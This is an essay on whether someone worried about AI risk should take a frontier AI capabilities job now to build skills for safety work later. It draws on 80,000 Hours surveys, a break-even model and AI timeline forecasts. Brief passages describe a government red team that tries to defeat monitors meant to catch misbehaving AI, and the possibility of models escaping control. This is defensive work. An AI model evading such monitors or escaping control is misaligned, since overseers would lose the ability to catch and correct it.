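# Taking an AI capabilities job now to work on AI safety later

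## The argument and who makes it

Some people who think advanced AI could cause a global catastrophe still take jobs that make AI more powerful. They expect those jobs to give them skills, contacts, a reputation and savings they can later use to reduce the danger. Much of the public advice on this plan comes from 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that helps people choose careers with a large social benefit and now concentrates on advanced AI. According to 80,000 Hours' *Work with us*, more than 3,000 people have told the organisation that they significantly changed their career plans because of its work.

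Consider an engineer two years out of university who has an offer from the pretraining team at a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Pretraining is the first stage of building a large language model, in which the model learns to predict text from an enormous body of data. Her job would be to make that stage faster and cheaper. She also worries that some future system will escape human control, and she wants to spend her career preventing that. No safety organisation has offered her a job, but she thinks one will after she has worked in pretraining for three years.

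Her prospective employer is a *frontier AI company*, one that trains the most capable general AI models. It has offered her a *capabilities role*, a job whose main effect is to make AI models more powerful. She eventually wants a *safety role*, a job whose main aim is to reduce catastrophic risk from AI, and she might find one at a nonprofit, at a government institute or elsewhere in the same company. Her *career capital* is the skills, credentials, contacts, savings and character she gains in one job that help her do more in later ones. A *switch* is a move from a capabilities role to a full-time safety role, and the *work-first plan* is to take the capabilities role now, intending to switch later.

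One job can meet both definitions, because a researcher may aim at safety and still make models more powerful. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and further training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) points out that many people consider this a technique for alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, and that it has arguably also sped up the whole field.

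Respondents to 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous advice*, a survey of people who know the field, disagree about how much the distinction between safety and capabilities work matters. Expert 8 finds the line too fuzzy to guide most decisions. Research on robustness, or on interpretability (how models work inside), can advance both, and even a pure gain in safety can do harm if it encourages a company to release a model that was otherwise too risky. Expert 9 agrees that much good alignment work has implications for capabilities but thinks the reverse is rare and accidental. Expert 6 would ignore the label and ask whether a project removes a bottleneck on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Expert 6 says the biggest category of such projects is work that makes training large models more efficient. The engineer has been offered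 a job doing that work, so her offer falls on the capabilities side even if the line is blurred elsewhere.

### Five premises

The case for accepting the offer comes down to five claims:

1. The job builds useful career capital.
2. That capital carries over to safety work.
3. She will make the switch.
4. Enough time will remain afterwards for her safety work to matter.
5. The harm she does meanwhile is smaller than the later gain.

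Any one of these can be false while the other four are true. She might learn little beyond one company's internal tools. She might learn a lot that safety employers can't use. Expert 1 gives fundraising and publicity for a frontier company as examples of work that can advance capabilities a lot while teaching few transferable skills. Pretraining engineering looks better on this count. Her skills might transfer perfectly, but she might never leave because the job is comfortable and she keeps getting promoted. The share of people with a work-first plan who go on to switch is the *follow-through rate*, and good training doesn't by itself raise it. She might leave in her third year as planned, but companies and governments might have made the important decisions the year before. Even if everything goes as she intended, her three years of speeding up pretraining might do more harm than her safety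 career makes up for.

These failures differ in how much harm they do. If the career capital proves useless, she loses some time. If she never switches, she goes on adding to capabilities for the rest of her career, so the harm grows and the safety work never happens. The better she is at speeding up AI, the sooner dangerous systems arrive, which also leaves her less time to carry out the plan.

Two other plans look similar but rest on different arguments. One is to join a safety team at the same company. The engineer would do safety work from the first day, with no switch to postpone, and 80,000 Hours counts some of these jobs among the most valuable anywhere, including alignment research and protecting trained models from theft. She would have to make sure she got the job she applied for, because 80,000 Hours has heard of companies suggesting that applicants for risk-reducing roles try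 out for other ones.

Alternatively, she could take the capabilities role and stay, hoping to make the company more careful from within. Her influence would then have to justify the job, and how often other people switch to safety work would hardly matter. Several survey respondents defend capabilities jobs partly or mainly by the influence they bring. Those arguments give limited support to a junior employee who plans to leave after three years.

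### What the informed people said

80,000 Hours asked 22 people whether someone who wants to help prevent an AI catastrophe should be open to roles that also advance capabilities. It chose the people it thought best informed, and already knew that they held a range of views. Eleven replied, and 80,000 Hours published their replies in full with minor edits. It considers that the replies reasonably represent the range of views in the wider group, and it may well be right. But they are a poor guide to how common each view is, because 80,000 Hours looked for variety and half of the people it asked did not reply.

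Five respondents are broadly in favour. Expert 1 would tell an early-career person to "probably go for it" if she gets into a frontier company and the work suits her better than the alternatives. Expert 1 thinks a junior employee's investment in herself probably does more good than her contribution to capabilities does harm. Expert 1 also advises her to ask about the company's safety teams before joining, and would be most excited by an alignment researcher who spends some years inside such companies and some outside them.

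Expert 4 sees considerations of similar size on both sides and warns against confidence in any answer. They tentatively favour taking a capabilities role to learn, provided the person keeps friends who worry about AI risk and keeps reading research on it. They oppose it without those precautions. Expert 4 thinks taking such a role to lobby for safety makes sense only at a very senior level.

Expert 10 thinks faster capabilities progress is bad, but that one engineer usually adds so little to it that career capital and other benefits outweigh the harm. The expert's conditions are that the employee watches what the company does, speaks up when something troubles her, and spends at least 95 per cent of her working time doing the job well, because people take criticism more seriously from a high performer. She should also avoid any financial or psychological situation that would make leaving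 too hard.

Expert 8 worries least about harm, arguing that one more researcher makes little difference when billions of dollars are already going into capabilities. The expert wants people who care about AI risk to spread out across machine learning, both to learn skills that safety work will need and to shape the field's norms.

Expert 11 argues instead that the most important factor is whether the first few companies to build transformative AI can deal with one another and the public in good faith. On this view, a capabilities job at a large company is worth taking if the employee can improve those relations, for instance by lowering one company's estimate of the probability that a rival will defect against it by 1 per cent, though a 0.1 per cent reduction might be too little. A junior pretraining engineer seems unlikely to manage even the smaller reduction. Expert 11 advises anyone who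 cannot judge such social situations to stay out of capabilities research.

Four respondents lean the other way. Expert 3 argues that capabilities are outpacing alignment, so the main effect of capabilities work now is to hasten disaster, and that benefits such as inside knowledge or cultural influence come nowhere near making up for this. Some alignment problems will need years of sequential work even once researchers have an AGI to study, so building AGI earlier loses time that can't be recovered. Expert 3 makes an exception for private teams that put alignment first and are capable of holding back an unsafe system. Expert 5 most strongly condemns publishing capabilities advances or drawing attention to them. Expert 9 stresses that top researchers are scarce, and that a talented person who chooses safety over capabilities both leaves more time for alignment work and speeds it up. Expert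 7, in a single sentence, accepts that some capabilities research is justified by a large benefit elsewhere but is sceptical by default.

The remaining two replies fit neither group. Expert 2 defends safety research that is closely tied to capabilities, such as amplification (methods that use AI assistance to extend what a human supervisor can judge), and does not discuss career capital. Expert 6 judges projects case by case and tells students not to worry, since most student projects matter very little. But Expert 6 would avoid bottleneck work that lacks a clear alignment benefit or careful mitigation, "even if there is a learning or career upside". That amounts to advising the engineer against the job, since the career upside is her reason for taking it and Expert 6 does not consider it sufficient.

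The survey supports her less than a count of five in favour and four against suggests. Experts 1, 4, 8 and 10 would let career capital help to justify a pretraining job, most of them with conditions. Expert 11 would ask for something she probably cannot provide. Experts 3, 5, 6, 7 and 9 would oppose the job by default.

### How 80,000 Hours changed its advice

80,000 Hours drew on these replies for its review of jobs at frontier companies, first published in June 2023. That version was fairly favorable to the work-first plan. It said that early in a career, career capital is probably the biggest effect of such a job and generally matters more than the work's direct impact, because a beginner has little impact, good or bad. It expected many capabilities roles, especially junior ones, to do no harm. But it judged that advancing capabilities broadly is "probably harmful", and it warned readers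 against working on the training efficiency of very large models unless they felt "awesome" about the company as a force for good. It guessed that it should sometimes recommend roles that could harmfully advance capabilities, but said it could easily change its mind.

The August 2024 revision is more guarded. By then OpenAI's board had fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, who regained control and replaced the board, and several senior safety staff had resigned over what they described as a lack of support. 80,000 Hours cites both episodes. Its list of advantages now refers to "some roles" with high potential to reduce risk instead of "many roles", and no longer includes the chance to shape a company's approach to safety. In the main text, 80,000 Hours now says that a wish to influence a company's culture or decisions should probably not be a big reason for joining. It also lists a new disadvantage,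 that financial and social incentives make it harder to think objectively about risk. Its advice to avoid certain roles unless the reader strongly trusts the company's leadership now covers the vast majority of jobs there, from model scaling to sales and human resources. The list of advantages still describes these jobs, in the same words as before, as "among the best and most robust ways to gain AI-specific career capital".

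The organisation deals with the work-first plan most directly in a footnote to its passage on career capital. There it asks whether a person may take a slightly harmful job for a while to do more good over a whole career, and reproduces Expert 8's reply as a detailed version of the case for doing so. It writes that it is "wary of this kind of argument" because people can use it to justify unethical actions, and it urges readers to try hard to build the same capital elsewhere. But it does not rule the argument out, because it thinks a ban on ever doing harm as part of a plan to do good would be too dogmatic.

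As of September 2026, 80,000 Hours still listed the review's last substantial update as August 2024, so its advice predates two years of rapid change in the industry. The review also discloses that Holden Karnofsky, who cofounded 80,000 Hours' largest funder, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

The organisation's job board has shifted further than the review has. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, complained that some of the board's listings at AI companies had no focus on safety and looked like lobbying or engineering support. Benjamin Hilton, who wrote the 2023 version of the review, replied in February 2024 that working at these companies "even in non-safety roles" can be the best career step for some readers, and called this the core reason for listing such jobs. By July 2025 the board's manager, Conor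 Barnes, was describing a policy of posting no capabilities roles at frontier companies. He also would not list a job he thought harmful in the hope that a reader would do less damage in it than someone else, because he considered this too morally fraught to suggest to a stranger.

The board still lists jobs for their career capital, and 80,000 Hours defended the practice in its policy as of June 2026. A listing endorses the role, not the organisation. 80,000 Hours argues that many powerful organisations do some harm but are too important to the problems at hand for socially minded people to ignore every job in them. A role that does little direct harm can be worth taking for the skills, even at a harmful organisation, if it is significantly better than the person's other options. The difference must be significant because working there may change the person's values and may signal support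 for harmful work. A role that directly causes a lot of harm "almost never" makes sense. Barnes gives less controversial examples of career-building jobs, such as learning how policy works at a think tank or practising securing AI systems at a cybersecurity firm. The engineer would not find her pretraining offer on the board, although the review stops short of advising her to refuse it.

### Where people stand

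Outright supporters of working in capabilities first think that a single person adds almost nothing to the pace of AI and may add a lot to safety later. Expert 8 is the nearest to an outright supporter in the survey. Most of the argument depends on how small one person's effect on the pace of AI is.

Experts 1, 4 and 10 support the plan on certain conditions, as does 80,000 Hours, though more reluctantly. They want the person to be early in her career, to keep ties with people outside the company who worry about AI risk, and to remain financially able to leave. Nearly all of these conditions address the claim that she will later switch to safety work, which suggests that even the plan's supporters see this as its weak point.

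People who say an engineer should never take a capabilities job object to the harm it does, whatever she does afterwards. 80,000 Hours describes a view on which it is wrong to speed up AI at all while nobody has a plan to make it safe, and people who hold that view may also favour a pause in AI development. Their answer would be the same however many people later moved into safety work. But someone who opposes frontier work can still support learning on the job elsewhere. Expert 5, one of the harshest critics in the survey, recommends looking for an AI company that keeps its research closed and does not advance the frontier of capabilities. 80,000 Hours likewise suggests firms that build AI products without advancing the frontier, along with academic groups, government institutes and nonprofit research organisations. If the engineer can get most of the same training at one of those, the case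 for the pretraining job depends on what more it would teach her.

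## When working first and switching later pays

If the engineer took the pretraining job, she would spend three years on it that she could have spent on safety, and her work would do some harm. But she may become better at safety work. Whether the job is worth taking depends on how much better she becomes, how likely she is to leave, and how many useful years remain when she does. A small model made for this report illustrates how these factors combine. Its inputs are round guesses, so only the pattern of its results deserves any trust.

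The unit of value is the good she would do in one year of safety work if she started today. The model needs five quantities:

- T is the number of years, counting from today, in which safety work still matters.
- t is the number of years she spends in the capabilities role.
- p is the probability that she then switches to safety.
- m is the *payoff multiplier*: how many times more she achieves per year in safety after the capabilities role than she could have achieved at the start.
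- h is the harm her capabilities work does per year.

If she switches, she has T − t years left, each worth m. The harm comes to h·t whether she switches or not. The expected value of the work-first plan is therefore

p·m·(T − t) − h·t

If she starts in safety today instead, she produces one unit a year for T years, which is T. The two options are equal when p·m·(T − t) = T + h·t. Dividing both sides by m·(T − t) gives the *break-even probability*, the chance of switching at which the plan does exactly as much good as the alternative:

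p* = (T + h·t) / (m·(T − t))

The plan is better than the alternative if her real chance of switching is above this figure. If the figure is above 1, the plan is worse even if she is certain to switch.

Suppose she stays three years (t = 3), the job doubles what she can do in safety (m = 2), and each year of pretraining work undoes a quarter of a year of safety work (h = 0.25).

| Situation | Value of the alternative | Value of the plan if she is certain to switch | Break-even probability |
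|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years left | 20 | 33.25 | 0.61 |
| 8 years left | 8 | 9.25 | 0.875 |
| 4 years left | 4 | 1.25 | above 1 |
| 8 years left, no safety job available | 0 | 9.25 | 0.075 |

With 20 years left, three years of preparation are a small part of that, and she needs a 61 per cent chance of switching to break even. However large T becomes, the break-even probability never drops below 1/m, which is one half here. If someone could start in safety now, expects the capabilities job to double her productivity, and thinks she is more likely to stay in it than to leave, she should turn it down on any timeline.

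With eight years left, the plan comes out ahead only if she is almost sure to leave capabilities work. With four years left, she would spend three on capabilities and have one to make up for it. The plan cannot come out ahead when T is below t·(m + h)/(m − 1), which is 6.75 years for these inputs.

Most of the loss comes from the safety work she doesn't do. If pretraining did no harm, the break-even probability at eight years would only fall from 0.875 to 0.8. But h is one of the most disputed numbers in the argument. Someone who thinks a year of pretraining does as much harm as a year of safety work does good would set h at 1, which would raise the break-even probability at eight years to 1.1.

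### When there is no safety job to take

In the last row of the table, the alternative is neutral work, which does neither good nor harm, and a 7.5 per cent chance of switching is enough. This looks like the engineer's position, since no safety organisation has made her an offer. But this comparison also favours the plan most, so she should check that neutral work really is her alternative before relying on it.

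Someone who has no safety job today may still be able to get one soon. In a May 2026 interview for 80,000 Hours, its cofounder Benjamin Todd described how people move into the field within months. They take a crash course in its main problems and organisations, choose a broad kind of work, and ask people at the places they'd like to join what would put them in the best position three months from now. Then they apply widely, including to fellowships lasting three months to two years, and use spare time to make something to show employers. Todd acknowledges that many of these jobs are very competitive. If a year of this would certainly get the engineer a safety job, her alternative with eight years left is worth 7, and the break-even probability rises from 0.075 to 0.775. If she gives herself only an even chance, it rises to 0.425.

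Todd suggests that people who get no offers spend a year or two learning a useful skill at a startup, in government or working on another cause. The engineer could also take a job at an AI company away from the frontier. Suppose that job did no harm and multiplied her later productivity by 1.8, compared with 2 for pretraining, and that she was equally likely to switch from either. With eight years left, pretraining would be better only if that likelihood was above 75 per cent. A small amount of harm easily cancels a small advantage in training, because the harm is certain and she gains the advantage only if she leaves.

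### What the direct path teaches

The formula holds the productivity of a person who starts in safety constant, although she would be learning too. Suppose that after three years in safety she becomes 1.5 times as productive. With eight years left, the direct path is then worth 3 + 1.5 × 5 = 10.5 instead of 8. The break-even probability becomes (10.5 + 0.75)/10, or 1.125, so the plan is worse than starting in safety even if she is certain to switch. With 20 years left, the plan can still be better, but she now needs an 86 per cent chance of switching, up from 61 per cent.

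The multiplier m compares the engineer after three years of pretraining work with the engineer today. But if she turns the job down, she will also improve by working on safety. Compared with herself after three years of safety work, she would be a third more effective rather than twice as effective. For the plan to break even at eight years, m would have to be 2.25 if she was certain to switch to safety and 4.5 if she had an even chance of switching. Expecting to learn a great deal in the capabilities job is therefore a weak reason to accept it unless she has also considered what she would learn in safety over the same period. Which job teaches more is an empirical question, and the answer probably differs between infrastructure engineering and, say, research on how to evaluate dangerous models.

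Todd's interview offers a little evidence that direct work builds careers too. Around 2015 and 2016, 80,000 Hours put out a mini call to action to start working on AI. According to Todd, people who followed it are now often in senior positions at the key nonprofits, on safety research teams or in government, and he almost wishes he had done the same. This is his impression of the people who stayed and succeeded, and the field was tiny when they joined, so a newcomer in 2026 may not rise as quickly.

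### What the model leaves out

Donations could change the result more than any other factor in the engineer's favour. Todd argues that money still buys a lot in AI safety, and gives the example of METR, a nonprofit that measures how close AI systems are to automating AI research. Its staff told him that they had about 30 excellent projects and the capacity to do one or two in the next quarter. METR has to hire technical people who could earn huge salaries in capabilities work. If the engineer gave away part of her pay, the good this did each year would be subtracted from h. Modest giving barely matters, because even donations that exactly cancel the harm lower the break-even probability at eight years only to 0.8. To lower it to one half, her yearly donations would have to do as much good as 1.25 years of her own safety work. That is conceivable on a frontier salary if a safety organisation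 can use the money to hire someone at least as good as her, but much of the case for taking the job would then depend on her donations.

The model also leaves out good she might do inside the company. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?*, a 2026 advice page, tells frontier company employees that they have "rare expertise and influence that may disappear soon". For example, it says OpenAI staff raised concerns publicly and privately about the company's political activities, which led to clarifications and commitments from OpenAI. Such influence would also reduce h, but a new pretraining engineer shouldn't count on having much of it by acting alone.

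The formula also favours the plan by counting harm only from the first three years, although she will presumably keep doing capabilities work if she never switches. Counting that harm over the full eight years raises the break-even probability only from 0.875 to 0.89 when a safety job is available, but more than doubles it, from 0.075 to 0.18, when the alternative is neutral work. Since 0.18 is still low, the case for the plan remains much stronger for people who have no way into safety.

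Finally, the model adds up years of work as if their order made no difference. In the 80,000 Hours survey, Expert 3 argues that some work has to be done in sequence. For example, a problem might take 20 years to solve without an AGI to study and 10 years with one, when disaster comes only five years after AGI is invented. A researcher who starts late can't make up for the lost time, even with twice the skill. Expert 3 also accepts that some other alignment work will become much easier once AGI exists, which is a reason to value later years more. Both effects are possible, and nobody knows their relative size.

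### How many years are left

With the inputs above, the plan can beat the direct path only if T is at least 6.75 years, or at least 10.5 years if the direct path includes learning. Counting from late 2026, safety work would have to keep mattering until the second half of 2033 in the first case and until 2037 in the second.

Forecasters estimate when AI systems will reach particular capabilities, not T itself. Human safety work could lose its value before a given milestone, if AI systems have already escaped control, or well after it, if people still have to supervise the systems that do the research. The published forecasts range from about one year to more than twenty.

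The shortest timelines come from the AI Futures Project, the research group behind *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very fast AI progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, posted in November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. They mean, roughly, AI that a company would rather rely on alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. They also put the chance that AI can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at between 35 and 65 per cent. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development down by much. If safety work by humans stops mattering at about that point, T is one or two years, and the engineer would still be in her capabilities role when that time ran out.

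Lifland and colleagues' main new evidence is METR's estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it did historically, with AI accounting for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. They convert this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of so large an effect by November. Their extrapolations put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between February 2027 and mid-2028. The post deserves some caution because METR would not have been surprised by a true overall speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and because Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warn of possible modelling errors, although they doubt that any would overturn the main conclusion.

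The group's forecasts have also changed considerably within one year. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. An automated coder is AI that a company would choose to keep over all its human software engineers, which is a lower bar than replacing its researchers. In August, the AI Futures Project reported only slightly shorter timelines, and Brendan Halstead gave the automated coder a 60 per cent chance of arriving by January 2030 and 80 per cent by January 2035. By November, all of them expected the harder milestone of replacing researchers to be reached in 2027. An engineer who had accepted a three-year job in August based on Halstead's forecast would have had to rethink that decision within months.

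Other close observers think the group has moved too far. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50 per cent, "but not so far under". If nobody slows down, he would be surprised, though not shocked, to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, rejects the short forecasts more firmly. Using OpenAI and Google data on how AI performs on real work inside those companies, he finds the work messier and the tasks much shorter than benchmarks imply. From June to October 2026, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's systems completed 80 per cent of the time grew far more slowly than either *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's benchmark would predict. METR's estimate, however, is about Anthropic, and Naam uses little or no Anthropic data because the company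 has not published comparable detail, so he and METR are examining different things at different companies.

The longest forecasts come from larger panels. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey from April and May 2026. The median AI expert expected AGI in 2050, and the median superforecaster, a person with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments, expected it in 2047. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100. The survey defines AGI as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, and safety work might lose much of its value before AI can do that. If T were 24 years, the break-even probability would be 0.59, or 0.84 with learning on the direct path.

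Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, as did Todd himself. Leaders of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic, and a reader who expected their six-month promises to take six to 18 months would have done well. These results are a good reason to discount a median of 2047 or 2050, but not enough to replace those dates with 2027, since a forecaster can be wrong about the next 18 months and still be right that some later obstacle will take decades. The survey also predates METR's report on Anthropic by several months.

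### Todd's advice for three timelines

In the May interview, Todd recommends planning around three scenarios. In the first, frontier company staff are right that they will have an automated AI researcher within a couple of years, and AGI follows between about 2028 and 2030. In the second, they are somewhat too optimistic, growth in computing power slows, and the automated researcher arrives in the early 2030s. In the third, the current approach stops producing gains fairly soon, more computing power becomes too expensive, and progress stalls, potentially for several decades. The longer the timeline, the more valuable it is to build career capital and explore.

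He describes two ways of choosing between them. One is to act as if the shortest scenario is true, because AGI would then arrive when the world is least prepared and each contribution would matter most. If that turns out to be wrong, the person can do something else later and has probably not closed off many options. The opposing approach is to start from what the person can do now. A student who has just begun university might not graduate by 2029. Someone who has spent ten years rising in government might be able to help 10 or 100 times as much as a new graduate, so the student may do more good by planning for a later date, even though she risks being too late.

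Todd averages these views and concludes that most people should plan for a date somewhat later than the shortest scenario. He puts the best year for impact where a person's rising ability crosses the falling leverage of work on AI. The crossing point depends on the units of the two curves, so it is better to compare their rates of change. If a graduate becomes 40 per cent more useful over a year while the value of any given contribution drops by 20 per cent, she will have 12 per cent more impact by waiting that year. An established researcher who improves by only 10 per cent will have 12 per cent less. This agrees with Todd's advice that younger people should lean towards the medium scenario and established people can concentrate on the short one. He doesn't think most people should act as if only the next three years count, but he sees much more reason for urgency than there was ten years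 ago.

The engineer is two years out of university, so she belongs with the younger group, but that alone doesn't make the pretraining job a good choice. If the three scenarios have T values of 3, 6 and 25 years and are equally likely, her break-even probability without learning on the direct path is 0.725, and 88 per cent of the plan's benefit comes from the third scenario, the long plateau. In the first scenario she gets nothing for her preparation, and in the second she has three years left to use it. If she puts the chances at 50, 40 and 10 per cent instead, the break-even probability rises above 1. The plan therefore depends heavily on the long plateau, and a person who thinks one is unlikely has little reason to adopt it unless she has no direct way into safety work.

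### Is long preparation still worthwhile?

The strongest case for long preparation rests on multipliers much bigger than 2. If safety work matters for 20 years (T = 20), a harmless ten-year government career that makes someone ten times as useful, Todd's lower figure, breaks even at only a 0.2 probability that she uses the preparation. If she is certain to use it, the preparation is worthwhile once T exceeds about 11 years. A beginner who can contribute little at first also gives up little by waiting. The AI Futures Project's August and November forecasts leave out any substantial deliberate slowdown, so a pause or an agreement to go slower would lengthen T and make preparation more valuable.

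This argument helps the engineer's case less than it seems to. Todd's comparison concerns ten years in government, and he doesn't claim that three years of pretraining work would make anyone ten times as useful. He also compares a veteran with a new graduate, rather than with someone who has spent those ten years working directly on AI risk. And someone who prepares in government can hope for a slowdown without working against it, whereas the engineer would spend her days making pretraining faster.

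People with short timelines reply that preparation is worth nothing if it ends too late, however large the multiplier. Mowshowitz considers a plan bad if it assumes more time than a fast 2027 would allow, or if it stakes everything on 2027 with no fallback if events take longer. A three-year stay in pretraining fails the first test. A safety job taken now passes both, because it contributes in 2027 and keeps building skill for 2035. Uncertainty about timelines is therefore a reason for anyone with a reasonable safety offer to accept it.

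Without such an offer, she can still make the plan less fragile by shortening the stay. Suppose one year in the capabilities role made her 1.5 times as productive. With four years left, the break-even probability against a direct start would be 0.94. A three-year stay that doubled her productivity could not beat a direct start at any probability. She could apply for safety jobs throughout that one year and decide again at the end of it, using the latest forecasts. She would also have to be willing to leave sooner than planned, when her employer would probably like her to stay.

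## What frontier work builds and what safety employers want

The model above assumed that three years of pretraining work would double what the engineer can achieve in safety. The doubling was a guess, but we can compare what the job would give her with what safety employers say they need. She would gain skill, inside knowledge, a credential, contacts and savings, and a safety employer would value some of these far more than others.

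### Engineering skill

A pretraining run spreads one computation over thousands of chips for weeks or months. The engineer would learn to divide the work between machines, find out why a run has slowed or become unstable, and change code that no single person fully understands. In early 2024, yams, Jones and colleagues interviewed 31 people in AI safety for MATS, a programme that pairs aspiring safety researchers with experienced mentors. They reported that nearly every role at a frontier company requires very good software engineering, because many developers would be lost in such large codebases.

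Safety research uses the same skills. In a reply to that report, a member of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote that *Scaling Monosemanticity*, a paper that picked out recognisable concepts inside one of the company's large models, would have been impossible without research engineers. FAR.AI, a safety research nonprofit, accepts high-performance computing as a specialism for its *Senior Research Engineer* job. It lists training across many machines and making code run faster on graphics chips, which is close to what the engineer would do all day.

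How much of her experience carries over depends on the team she joins. Reinforcement learning probably carries over best, because alignment training uses the same methods with different rewards. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, and the training strengthens whatever earns a reward. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was recruiting until 30 September 2026 for a team that tries to defeat the monitors companies use to catch misbehaving AI. UK AISI's advertisement, *Control Red Team*, lists working with tools for fine-tuning language models (training an existing model further) or for evaluating them among the essential skills, and reinforcement learning among the desirable ones.

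Pretraining comes second. The engineering skills carry over to safety work, as FAR.AI's requirements suggest. But she would also spend much of her time learning things like how to mix training data for the largest runs, which few safety organisations could afford.

Infrastructure skills carry over almost completely to safety work, but an engineer could learn them in many other places. METR (2026) advertised for an engineer to run its cloud systems and required at least eight years of professional experience with cloud infrastructure, all of which an applicant could have gained at a bank. But UK AISI lists experience running machine learning infrastructure at a large organisation as desirable, so an AI company would be somewhat better preparation than a bank.

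Product roles teach the least about models. They can teach people and project management, skills that growing safety organisations need. However, yams and colleagues found that people with these skills are in good supply outside AI safety and that organisations often hire them with little background in the field. Frontier companies have no particular advantage in teaching these skills. This ordering of roles is a judgement based on job advertisements, since nobody seems to have compared how people from each kind of team did in safety work.

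### Inside knowledge

She would also see how a company makes its models in practice, including which checks staff skip when a deadline is close. This knowledge matters most for people who test a company's safeguards from outside. To judge whether a monitor would stop a model from escaping, a tester has to know what the model could reach. UK AISI therefore lists as "highly desirable" a good working understanding of the infrastructure, experiments and security weaknesses in frontier companies' internal deployments. In *Member of Technical Staff, Research*, METR asks for familiarity with how frontier research projects succeed and fail.

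A pretraining engineer would learn a great deal about training runs but might see little of how the company monitors its AI agents. Confidentiality would also limit what she could share after leaving.

Advising governments also requires knowing how they work. In late 2025 MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in AI safety. They reported that many technically strong candidates don't know which agencies exist, how Congress differs from the executive branch or how officials make policy, and that people mostly learn this by working in government. A former pretraining engineer could explain a training run to a minister, but she would have to learn from someone else, or in another job, how to turn that knowledge into a rule.

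The best evidence for the work-first plan concerns safety jobs inside frontier companies. MATS Research distinguishes safety research at these companies from implementation, which means building safety measures into products without making them worse at coding or following instructions. Implementation takes senior engineering skill, and people can't study it outside a frontier company. The companies fill these roles largely with their own engineers, who already know the systems, and candidates from fellowships struggle to get in. Three years in pretraining could therefore put the engineer ahead of most outsiders for these roles, provided she wants to stay at the company.

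### Credentials, contacts and savings

80,000 Hours lists an impressive credential among the benefits of a frontier job, but safety employers seem to care less about it than one might expect. According to MATS Research, these employers put the most trust in their own experience of working with a candidate, or in a strong endorsement from a colleague they trust. UK AISI writes that it is "less interested in credentials as such" and does not require a computer science degree or a first-author paper. The company's name probably matters more in public testimony, because legislators can't test a witness's technical skills themselves.

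80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025) summarises replies from 38 leaders of AI safety organisations. Respondents strongly advised job seekers to publish their work so that employers can see that it is good. A pretraining engineer can rarely do this, because her company keeps her best work secret.

Her references from capabilities work may not help her much with safety employers either. Employers told MATS Research that generic academic references are nearly useless, because every professor calls their students brilliant, but that a calibrated assessment from a known safety researcher carries substantial weight. A hiring manager at a small safety nonprofit may likewise not know how to interpret praise from her pretraining manager. She would do better to work with the company's safety researchers. Expert 1 in 80,000 Hours' anonymous survey thinks employees can shift a capabilities role towards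 safety projects a reasonable fraction of the time, and that doing so usually makes what they learn more useful later. Such projects might also get her a reference that a safety employer trusts.

Savings from a frontier job matter more for some later moves than for others. METR's *Member of Technical Staff* has advertised a salary of $286,000 to $503,000, and its *Platform Engineer, Application Security* $328,000 to $579,000. METR's *Careers* page describes its base salaries as competitive with top AI companies, so a frontier employee who moved there would mainly give up company shares. UK AISI mostly offers £65,000 to £145,000, so a few years of frontier pay would make that move much easier. Savings would also help someone who wants to do independent research or found an organisation, and they make it easier to leave a frontier job for any of these options.

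### What safety employers ask for

The advertisements in the table come from METR, UK AISI and Redwood Research, a nonprofit known for work on controlling AI systems that may be misaligned. None of the three employers requires applicants to have worked at a frontier company.

| Job | Main requirements | Frontier company experience |
|---|---|---|
| METR, technical role (2024 or earlier) | Varied technical and managerial skills, listed as extras | A bonus |
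| METR, evaluations research (2025 or earlier) | Substantial experience with frontier language models; strong publications or several years of hard machine learning work | Not mentioned |
| METR, cloud infrastructure (2026) | Eight years of cloud work | Not mentioned |
| UK AISI, control red team (2026) | Running experiments on frontier models independently; strong engineering | Not required; knowledge of companies' internal practice highly desirable |
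| Redwood Research, technical roles | Interest in AI safety; communication; machine learning and software experience | Not mentioned |

Safety employers often ask for experience *with* frontier models, but people can get it without working at a frontier company, by using a public API or fine-tuning open-weight models. However, job advertisements list minimum requirements. The person hired may well exceed them, and METR or Redwood might choose a former frontier engineer over an otherwise equal candidate even if the advertisement didn't ask for that background.

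When employers describe their needs at more length, they mostly ask for independence. MATS Research found that organisations have too few senior researchers to supervise newcomers, so they choose people who can contribute at once with little help. BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, reports in *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* that hiring managers struggled most to find people who can own and lead a piece of work and who care deeply about AI risk. Junior people are plentiful by comparison. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) projects that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish technical research fellowships that year.

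This strengthens the case for working in capabilities first. The engineer would compete with all those fellows today, but in three years she might be one of the experienced people employers can't find. According to yams and colleagues, most successful "Iterators" (researchers who run experiments quickly and learn from the results) had first proved themselves in another field, often as engineers in industry or academia. But yams and colleagues didn't specifically mention frontier companies, and they were describing people who had successfully moved into safety work.

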